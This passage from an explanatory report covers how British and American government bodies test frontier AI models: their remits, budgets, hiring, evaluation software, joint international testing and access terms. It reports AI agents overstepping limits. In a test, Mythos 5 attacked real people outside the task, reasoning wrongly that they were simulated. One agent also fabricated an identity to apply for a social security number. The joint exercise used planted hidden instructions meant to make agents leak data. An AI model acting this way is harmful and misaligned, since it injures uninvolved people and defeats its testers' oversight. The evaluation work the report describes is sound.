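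He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer partnerships with the defence laboratory Dstl, the National Cyber Security Centre and the rest of the national security community. He also promised that the institute would take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. Open models and security had, however, been in scope since 2023, and staff wrote in *Early lessons* that their societal impacts team had already begun to consider criminal misuse.

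Kyle wrote that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and ...". He said his department dealt with those subjects elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

Bias was part of the AI Safety Institute's first programme, so Kyle was wrong about bias when he presented the new name as a better description of priorities the team had "always" had. In February 2024 the institute published a test of whether language models give biased career advice. Researchers described teenagers with various interests to a model and changed details such as sex or the parents' occupations. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, but 13% of the time when the same teenager had less affluent parents. In the second case,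 it usually suggested becoming a historian.

But the institute had already begun to move away from this work, and Kyle seems to have made that change official. In *Early lessons*, staff described their research on societal impacts with examples about manipulation and the safety of AI advice, and did not mention bias.

He kept loss of control in AISI's remit. His statement cited the international report led by Bengio, which warned that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. For AISI, then, "security" includes some risks that have no human attacker.

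### The American changes

When the two original institutes opened in 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in remarks published by the UK Government that they would work together on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and on safety standards. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, changed the approach on 3 June 2025, when he announced that he was turning the American institute into CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

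Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence promised that AI would remain secure to "our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School called the language "somewhat contradictory" and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more favourable, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

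Both readings are partly right. Testing for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons survived, as did voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick also emphasised competition with other countries, and he told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not mention loss of control, though his "such as" leaves room for it.

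Most of the assessments of particular models that the centre has published since then, according to NIST's list, cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which reflects the interest in foreign systems.

NIST also took "safety" out of the name of its consortium of outside organisations in May 2026. It told The National (2026) that the new name, the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. President Trump's order a few days later, on 2 June, probably mattered more to CAISI, because it gave the NSA, not CAISI, the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST's director was to be among those consulted on the classified tests and the voluntary framework, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA must consult on each designation.

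CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so an intelligence agency now makes the most sensitive judgement about hacking. CAISI continued to test models, including GPT-5.6 that summer.

The autumn renaming changed the work much less. It followed the White House's executive order of 29 September on terminology, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The six tasks on the centre's web page are almost word for word those Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name could mislead readers, because outside government "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses human abilities, and the centre tests ordinary commercial models.

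By October the NSA had its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which joined CAISSI and other agencies in issuing advice on AI incidents (NSA, 2026). Developers now deal with at least two federal centres with similar names and overlapping interests, despite Lutnick's plan for a primary point of contact.

### AISI moves to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI since 2023, and divided its work among other departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, AISI went to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Two days later the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specified that AISI was in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet,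 which combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office.

Ministers described the move as a change of location and announced no new duties for AISI. Most of the second announcement was about a new AI Taskforce, based in the same office, that aims to improve public services and increase economic growth. The taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister.

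The new arrangement partly reverses the November 2023 decision to separate AISI from the government's work on adoption (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). AISI remains a separate organisation, but it again sits alongside the officials responsible for adoption.

AISI may benefit from being close to the prime minister, since its warnings about a dangerous model would pass through fewer departments. But an office committed to rapid adoption may find some of those warnings inconvenient, which is partly a question of the institute's independence. The move also showed how little protection a non-statutory body has. Burnham was able to transfer AISI as part of a wider reorganisation, with one sentence about it in each announcement.

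### Should the remit be narrow?

Supporters of a security remit can argue that the bodies have limited capacity. AISI said in early 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model, and each study of bias leaves less time for other work. Academic teams can also run tests that require no secret government knowledge, such as the one on career advice.

A narrow remit may also help a body survive a change of government. Most politicians agree that AI should not help people make chemical weapons, but disagreements about bias and misinformation soon turn into arguments about politics and free speech. The American centre kept its core testing work under a president who was hostile to much of his predecessor's AI policy, probably in part because it focused on national security.

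Critics reply that a narrow remit leaves out harms that people already experience. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, interpreted the British change as a move away from building reliable and ethical systems towards fighting attacks and crime. She also reported objections that AI safety includes transparency, bias and responsible use. A government with early access to a model can find a bias before the product reaches millions of people, while outside researchers usually have to wait for the release.

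Kyle answered that other parts of his department would deal with bias. But a competition that funds solutions to discrimination does not test frontier models before release, and the department has since been broken up. The fact sheet on its closure mentions neither of the programmes he named.

Officials may also think of security only as defence against enemies and overlook harms that involve no attacker, such as an AI agent deleting a company's records by mistake or a model resisting correction. Kyle's statement avoided this problem by including risks from the models themselves. Lutnick's list is weaker on this point because nothing in it clearly requires CAISI to study those risks.

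On balance, a testing body with at most a few hundred staff has good reason to put severe risks first. The British decision to drop bias is harder to defend, because the body was the only public one with early access to models and ministers did not give an equivalent job to anyone else.

### Has the state certified a model it tested?

Suppose AISI tests a model and publishes little or nothing, and the company releases the model a week later. A customer might reasonably think the government had found it acceptable.

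Formally, the government has not certified anything. A certifier announces that a product meets a known standard, and here there was no standard or announcement. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute also told developers that it made no "representations or warranties" about the accuracy of its feedback.

The institute's silence is hard to interpret. The testers may have found nothing serious, found a problem that the company fixed or decided to accept, or run out of time. AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. When it released findings on several models in May 2024, it declined to name the models or their developers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Without the names, readers could not use the findings to choose a safer product.

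A company can still benefit when testing looks like government approval. In June 2026, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing out that American and British testers had found no universal jailbreak. That was relevant evidence, but it was the result of a particular search and did not mean that either government had judged the whole model safe.

The release of GPT-5.6 came closer to certification, because the government had approved the early customers and, according to an account the White House disputed, the wider launch too. But nobody published a standard that the model had met, so the public could not tell what any approval meant.

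A testing body could reduce the confusion by publishing a short notice for each model it examines, listing the version, the dates, the risks tested and any important tests it could not finish. The notice would not be a certificate. But if AISI also published capability thresholds and reported that a model was below them, companies and customers would probably treat the result as a pass, even if the institute did not call it one.

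## Money, staff, tools and shared work

Publishing a notice about each tested model would cost a government very little, but testing the models requires people whom AI companies also want to hire, a lot of computing power, and a safe place to run a model that may be good at hacking. Governments differ widely in how much of these resources they have.

### State technical capability

*State technical capability* is a government's ability to examine AI without relying on what developers say. It consists of people, computing power, software, secure facilities and classified knowledge.

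Technical staff are the hardest resource to get and keep. A government can rent computers and copy software, but it still needs people who can decide what to test and notice when a result looks wrong. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The computing power that testers need depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model usually runs on the developer's machines and testers reach it over the internet, so they mainly need a budget for usage. An open-weight model has to run on hardware that the testers control. Testing either kind is getting more expensive, because recent agents solve harder tasks when they have longer to work. AISI lists among its resources priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in two national programmes. That figure is the value of machines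 it shares with other researchers, so it is a poor guide to how much computing the institute uses.

A secure facility for this work is mostly a sealed computer environment, where an agent can attack mock targets but cannot reach real ones. In 2026, during a routine hacking test in AISI's own environment, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October AISI described recent changes to the security of its tests and acknowledged that more work remained.

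AISI gets some of its classified knowledge through its links with the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's director sat on the institute's advisory board in 2024.

### Building it or buying it

A government could instead pay a company or non-profit to do the testing. This would often be quicker, since a contractor already has a team and can pay market wages. The government can also end the contract if the work is poor.

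A government that buys testing from contractors mostly loses control and institutional knowledge. It cannot freely share secrets with a contractor, who may also want the developers as clients. When the contract ends, much of the expertise leaves too. Without its own experts, the government will struggle to judge the contractor's work, so it needs some in-house capability even to buy testing well.

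A government that builds its own permanent testing team has to pay for it in quiet months as well as busy ones and compete for staff with much richer employers. It may also miss whatever that one team misses.

AISI studied hacking tests with the security company Irregular, paid the research group Epoch AI to interview scientists about automating AI research, and offered bounties to outsiders who designed new evaluations. It also has more than £15 million to give out in grants. Some of the money for outside research comes from the industry. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI put £5.6 million into AISI's Alignment Project, which has over £27 million for about 60 projects on making AI systems act as intended.

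Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to buy more testing. They propose that AISI help set requirements for testing AI in sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify British firms that meet them. Departments could then choose from the certified firms. This seems a good arrangement for routine checks, because the government would still decide what counts as a competent test. It would work less well for a new frontier model with unusual hacking abilities, because nobody yet knows what the requirements should be.

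The same paper says that AISI should not become a research funder, because its staff are already at risk of taking on too much. AISI already funds research on a modest scale. Grants take staff time, but they also let the institute use researchers who would never join the civil service.

### How much governments spend

Governments announce these budgets for different periods, so the totals are misleading until they are converted to yearly sums.

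AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. That was correct for the year to March 2026, but the official plan for later years was lower. DSIT (2025), the science department that then housed the institute, planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, which makes the £240 million commitment:

4 × £60 million = £240 million

The commitment was therefore a cut of £6 million a year, or about 9%, before inflation. DSIT expected its total research budget to grow in real terms over the same period. It said the money would "maintain current operations" and warned that all the figures in the plan were a guide. For 2026/27, the plan gave the National Measurement System, which looks after the country's measurement standards, £131 million, more than twice as much as AISI.

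Ministers changed course a year later. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, they promised AISI an additional £120 million but did not specify the period it would cover. If the government spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual funding to about £100 million. Over a longer period, it would add less each year.

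The US centre, CAISI, has far less money. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for AI at NIST (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*). IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. The figures may differ because an agency can sometimes support a centre from its other funds. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks on AI readiness under the president's AI Action Plan.

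Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* valued the extra £120 million at $161 million in October 2026. That rate, about $1.34 to the pound, makes it easier to compare funding in the two currencies.

| Budget | Announced sum | Per year in pounds | Per year in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million for one year | £66 million | $88 million |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30, before the October 2026 increase | £240 million over four years | £60 million | $80 million |
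| CAISI, 2026 appropriation (Almeida) | $10 million for one year | £7 million | $10 million |
| CAISI, operating budget (IFP) | $15 million | £11 million | $15 million |
| CAISI, estimated need (IFP) | At least $84 million a year | £63 million | $84 million |

On these figures, AISI has between five and nine times as much money as CAISI. The amount IFP thinks CAISI needs is almost exactly what AISI already gets.

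The gap between CAISI and AISI exaggerates the difference between the two countries, though. CAISI works with other federal agencies that have their own experts and computers. One of them, the NSA, runs the classified hacking tests. AISI also works with British security agencies, but it does more of the testing itself.

Canada's institute is closer in size to CAISI. In its April 2024 budget, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years to create its institute. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's funding.

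Even the British budget is small next to what developers can afford. The October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits are valued at the price customers pay, so they cost the companies less than the same amount in cash. Still, £200 million is more than three times the planned yearly budget of the body that tests their models.

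The package also gave money for related work to several other bodies, including £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This adds to the state's capability, but it may make it harder for AISI to recruit, because the new bodies will compete for some of the same people.

### Hiring 100 specialists into a civil service

The science department employed one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, according to his account in AISI's *Fourth progress report*. When that report came out a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. By spring 2026 it had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

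The ordinary hiring rules would have made this growth difficult. British departments normally have to fill jobs through fair and open competition, which protects the civil service from patronage but takes time. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI companies often take one week from receiving an application to the new employee starting work. A good candidate could have accepted another job before a government panel met.

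In 2024, AISI asked the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help. Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. The department argued that it had to set up the team urgently and that the rest of government lacked the necessary AI skills.

Together they tried a new method called *class approvals*. The commission approved a type of job in advance, along with conditions for filling it, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then hire a small number of people within those limits. The commission monitored the appointments and raised the number of exemptions the department could use after AISI had shown that it followed the conditions. The commission has since offered the method to other organisations.

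Outsiders can check only some of the hiring exemptions. The commission publishes those it approves at Pay Band 2, a senior grade, and above. Most researchers are probably below that level, so the public has to trust the commission's monitoring for them. The exemptions speed up hiring, but they are meant to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, so staff may also leave sooner.

Pay is a harder problem. AISI has placed some jobs outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff, and in an advertisement for one research post it justified this by the depth of expertise required. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless describe its salaries as lower than private-sector ones. The institute can offer other attractions, such as the chance to test several rival companies' models and advise ministers about them. Some of its senior staff came from developers, so at least a few people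 have been willing to accept lower pay for such work.

AISI also widened its pool of candidates. In May 2024 it announced a San Francisco office, partly to find staff in the United States. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's stricter nationality rules. Some posts require security vetting, so a foreign researcher who cannot get clearance might build tools or study safeguards but be unable to see secret information or work on tests that use it.

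Secondments, in which one organisation lends an employee to another, are a cheaper way to share scarce staff. The UK's 2024 agreements with the United States and Canada both provided for secondments. These may be most useful to the smaller partner, whose employee returns knowing how a large team works.

The AI Security Institute has changed directors at least twice since November 2024, when Oliver Ilott held the post. Beaumont was director by December 2025, and by November 2026 there were two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The technical leadership has been steadier, which probably matters more for the quality of the tests. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since May 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, were still in place in 2026.

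### Inspect and the tools around it

AISI's best-known software is Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to a model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what the model did. It can handle long conversations, give a model tools, and use a second model to grade the first one's work.

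A research team could write all this code itself, and many once did, but small differences between programs can change a score. If one team allows a model three attempts and another allows ten, their results are not comparable, and a reader may never learn why. A common framework makes such choices easier to see and repeat.

AISI released Inspect as free, open-source software in spring 2024. It has since published several additions:

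- *Inspect Evals*, a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations;
- a sandboxing toolkit, for running agents in sealed environments;
- *Inspect Scout*, for analysing the long records that agents leave behind;
- *optstop*, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and so saves computing power.

In June 2026 the institute also released an engineering playbook and made public parts of the research systems behind its own evaluations. A new institute can run a test with Inspect, but it also needs to know how to organise the computers and records behind hundreds of tests, which is the kind of problem the playbook is meant to address.

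Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. DSIT calls it an "international reference point". DSIT has an interest in praising its own software, but outsiders could have chosen something else, so their use of Inspect is good evidence that it works.

AISI can publish the framework, which is the code that runs an evaluation, while keeping the test questions private.

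If everyone relies on one framework, a fault in it could distort all their results in the same direction, and agreement between two institutes would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Open code helps because outsiders can find and fix mistakes. Having alternatives also helps, such as Moonshot, the tool Singapore used for the most recent large joint test.

### The international network

By February 2026, the international network of institutes had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had done. Its members meet to compare methods and agree on good practice, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. They also run tests together.

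Their joint exercise on AI agents began in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the hacking tests. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The United States, a founding member, is not listed as a participant.

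The main aim was to learn how to test agents, so the report does not name the models. For the strand on fraud and leaks, the teams started with English tasks from public collections and rewrote many of them for agents. For example, a request for instructions for doing something harmful became an order to do it. The teams then translated the material into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. Each of the nine languages had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, such as a fake email program.

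Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to open a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest were ordinary jobs that a careless agent could do badly. In one, the user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

Singapore ran the tasks on two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely. People from the participating institutes judged the same behaviour, with each institute covering one to three languages.

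The large model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the small one about 23%. The large model's pass rate ranged from roughly 33% to 57% depending on the language. Overall, pass rates were slightly higher in English than in the other languages, but only because of the large model's results. The teams found no consistent pattern across the other languages.

These pass rates reflect both safety and competence, so they do not measure danger alone. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools, and agents failed around 30% of harmless tasks in English. Some translated tools also broke. Each combination of model and language ran only once, and a difference of two percentage points between languages amounted to about three tasks.

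The stronger of the two judging models disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. When they were wrong, both were usually too lenient. One task required an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judging models classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that tested a model in those languages and relied on an automatic judge could easily conclude that the model was safer than it was.

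A few agents also detected that the situation was artificial. One made up an identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and then advised the user to use "such simulations" responsibly. Clumsy design was partly to blame. For instance, a simulated search tool did not accept the real tool's commands. The teams recommended more realistic tools and closer attention to the agent's reasoning as well as the final outcome.

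Other members used the exercise to try their own ideas. The Korean team varied a setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception it could not explain. The French team rewrote the judges' instructions so that the judges no longer had to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew. Kenya contributed ten new tasks about fraud.

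No single institute could easily have done this alone. Singapore had the software and organised the work, but needed its partners to judge whether an answer in Farsi or Kiswahili made sense. The exercise was better as a test of methods than of models, as the organisers said they intended.

### Agreements between two countries

Some cooperation is too sensitive or too detailed for a network of ten, so institutes also make bilateral agreements. The most ambitious, signed by Britain and the United States in April 2024, includes shared access to models. It was still producing results in July 2026, when the two countries' institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking capabilities.

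The UK's newer agreements appear to be more limited. In May 2026 AISI and the Australian institute agreed to work together on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. A month later, the UK and Germany issued a joint statement about ensuring that developers build advanced AI safely and that governments understand the risks. Germany was not a founding member of the network in its own right, so the statement gives it a direct link with the UK that EU participation may not provide.

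Methods are easy for a testing body to share with partners, and AISI already gives many of its own away. Findings are harder to share because a developer may have shown its model to one government in confidence. Access to an unreleased model is the hardest to share, and a testing body usually cannot offer it to anyone without the developer's consent.

### Does a small country need its own?

Governments have a strong reason to share testing when a test is expensive and its result applies everywhere. If AISI finds that a model can break into a mock company network, the finding is as relevant to Australia or Kenya as it is to the UK. If ten governments repeated the test, they would take up the time of scarce specialists and frustrate developers.

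A country that relies wholly on others may find its partners unable or unwilling to help. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and British access stopped for 17 days. Any government that depended on AISI for early warnings would have lost them at the same time, with no say in the decision.

Some questions are also local, and a foreign institute has little reason to check how a model handles a country's smaller languages, its tax system or the software in its power stations. And a government needs someone who can read another institute's results critically. A minister could draw the wrong conclusion from the 46% pass rate in the joint exercise without an adviser to explain how the teams counted failures.

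A small team could do most of this. AISI spent £66 million in a year and had over 100 technical staff, so it spent at most £660,000 per technical employee, including computing, grants, offices and other staff's salaries. At that rate, 20 specialists would cost at most about £13 million a year. A team that uses free software and leaves the most expensive tests to its partners should spend less. AISI had already tested a model before release when it had only about 30 researchers.

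A rich country of five or ten million people can afford that, and it is probably worth the money. The team could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, check important results in the national language, and give the government something to offer in exchange for other countries' findings. The team would not need to copy AISI's whole programme.

A poorer country might reasonably join a regional body instead of building its own, much as EU members share the AI Office. It would need to place a few of its own specialists inside the shared body and have them report home. Otherwise it would receive conclusions without learning how to judge them.

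## Access: what the testers are given and on what terms

Even with the right staff and computers, a government can learn little about a closed model until the developer gives its testers access. The developer may give them an ordinary customer account, a private version with the safeguards switched off, or more extensive access. Access varies in when it starts, how long it lasts, how deep it goes, where the test runs, and who may see and publish the results. A developer can be generous in one respect and strict in another, so the statement that a testing body "had access" to a model is not very informative on its own.

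### When access starts and how long it lasts

The value of *pre-deployment access* depends on how early it begins. If testers find a dangerous skill while the developer is still training the model, the developer can change the training. It is too late to do so two days before the launch, and even postponing is awkward once the company has announced a date.

Repeated access matters too, because developers keep improving a model after testers first see it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes AISI's test of a newer version of Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, a month after the model's launch. The newer version completed one of AISI's mock networks in six of ten attempts. The original version had completed the same network in three of ten attempts in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests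 for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newer version also completed another network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts; no model had completed it before. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck. If AISI had lost access after April, its assessment of the model would have been out of date within weeks.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, warns against treating pre-release access as better in itself. Developers admit that many of their own tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and a benchmark score does not show how much a model would contribute to a real attack. Some of that contribution becomes clear only after release.

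### How deep access goes

Deeper access lets a tester answer questions that an ordinary customer cannot.

| What the tester gets | Questions it helps to answer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | What can a customer get the model to do? Can an attacker get past the safeguards? | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | How good is the underlying model at hacking or biology? | Whether the safeguards on the released version work |
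| The model's full written reasoning | What did it consider before it acted? Did it suspect a test? | Whether the written reasoning was the real cause |
| Fine-tuning (further training by the tester) | How easily could someone train the refusals away, or bring out a hidden skill? | What a better-funded attacker could do |
| Weights and internal activity | Does the model hold knowledge or tendencies that its answers do not reveal? | How to interpret much of what is inside |
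| Internal documents | What did the developer test, find and decide? | Whether the documents are complete |

*Weights* are the numbers that make up most of a model's parameters.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), groups these kinds of access into three levels. With *black-box* access, testers can send requests and see the answers, with only basic documentation. *Grey-box* access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer and the raw reasoning, and may include permission to fine-tune. *White-box* access includes the weights, the internal activity, the training data and the developer's own findings.

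Black-box testing has known weaknesses. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their expectations influence which ones they try. They may also misunderstand why the model gave a particular answer because they do not know how the developer built it.

The three levels do not fit every case. Testers can download the weights of an open-weight model without asking anyone and still know nothing about its training data. A developer can also let testers query a model without its safeguards over an ordinary internet connection. The testers then see only the model's answers, as in black-box testing, but learn things that no customer could.

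Anthropic's restricted Mythos models have fewer limits on cybersecurity and biology than the public Fable versions, and comparing the two shows that safeguards can affect test results. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the latest pair, reports that Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The page gives no Fable scores for its two cybersecurity benchmarks. A tester who had only Fable could learn whether the safeguards worked, but would struggle to measure the model's underlying hacking ability.

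Access to a model's reasoning can change how testers interpret an incident. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and studied what the model wrote as it worked. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

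Testers who saw only the model's actions would have known about the attack but not the model's excuse for it. If they had also read the reasoning and believed it, they might have thought the attack was an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Where the test runs and who sees the results

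Testing a closed model on the developer's own machines protects the weights, but it also lets the developer see the tests. A government cannot put secret knowledge about chemical weapons into a question that a private company will store. A developer that keeps the questions might also train a later model on them, even by accident, which would spoil the test. By default, Anthropic requires users of its Mythos models to let it retain data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though testing bodies may well have negotiated other terms.

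Running the model inside a classified government facility solves both problems, but the developer has to trust the government with something much closer to a copy of its product.

The tester's own facilities can also be the weak point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the July test, in which AISI had Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations. AISI has since changed its practice on internet access. After such an incident, a developer could reasonably ask about a testing body's containment before handing over another model without such safeguards.

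The right to see the results is separate from the right to publish them. In the United States, evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts. So a company that agrees to let a standards agency test its model may also be showing it to several other agencies.

AISI published its first account of the July incident on 4 August, although the facts were embarrassing for both AISI and Anthropic. Each published its own investigation on 23 October. Testers and developers can evidently agree to publish bad news, but outsiders do not know whether AISI had the right to publish or needed Anthropic's consent.

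### Why developers limit access

Developers worry mostly about losing control of a very expensive product. Hurel and colleagues developed their framework from three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. They list seven security risks that arise when outsiders get access:

- *model theft*: someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers;
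- *capability reconstruction*: someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model;
- *model manipulation*: someone with deep access alters the model, for example by planting a hidden behaviour;
- *jailbreak or safety bypass*: someone gets past the safeguards;
- *credential compromise*: someone steals a tester's login details;
- *accidental exposure*: a mistake makes sensitive material public;
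- *access persistence*: an account keeps working after the test has ended, and an intruder uses it.

The framework roughly rates how severe each of these risks is for each kind of access. It then proposes security measures and assigns responsibility for each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. Its principles come from ordinary cybersecurity. Testers should get only the access the test requires, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if an intruder will get in somewhere.

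Even shallow access can be unsafe. OpenAI suspected in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its own models on large numbers of answers from OpenAI's, which would have required only the ability to ask questions. The framework's treatment of time also shows a conflict between testing and security, because testers want to return to a model after each update, while good security means closing their accounts between visits.

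There is little evidence that outside testers cause leaks. The closest example in Hurel and colleagues' paper is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the whole model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of their other examples don't involve testing, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The developers' own defences are not especially strong, so a spy might find it easier to attack the developer than the tester. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lack security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models" (reported in Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

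The risk of theft is a good reason to keep a model's weights on the developer's machines, but a much weaker reason to deny testers access to a version without safeguards. Testers can use that version over a secure connection to measure dangerous skills without receiving a copy of the model.

The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, so applying it to AISI or CAISI takes some care. A state can vet its staff and provide secure rooms, which most small companies cannot. But states also run hacking operations, and a model without safeguards would be useful in those operations. A developer might worry about this when the tester has close links with an intelligence agency, particularly a foreign one.

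Legal exposure also makes companies cautious. RUSI notes that they are reluctant to open their models to the EU AI Office because it is a regulator. AISI and CAISI have an advantage because neither can issue fines. Developers also have a commercial reason to cooperate with the US government, since giving it early access to a model may help them win government contracts.

Nobody has settled how much access is enough. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code does not define "sufficient", as Hurel and colleagues point out, so a company can give very little and still call it sufficient. Hurel and colleagues do not try to define it either.

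### The American agreements

A *voluntary agreement* is a memorandum or contract under which a developer lets a testing body examine its models but may withdraw. The American institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety.

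On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and research, and they support testing in classified environments. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can examine abilities related to national security. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

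NIST wrote that companies "frequently" supply such models, not that they always do, and it did not disclose which companies do so. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* states that the models will undergo testing in classified environments, but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing. The article also describes the agreements with the three companies as renegotiated versions of earlier ones. According to NIST, the three agreements are new and build on "previously announced partnerships" that it had renegotiated, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

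NIST did not publish what had changed in the older partnerships, other than their fit with the administration's priorities. The announcement therefore does not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic now give CAISI more access than in 2024, or less.

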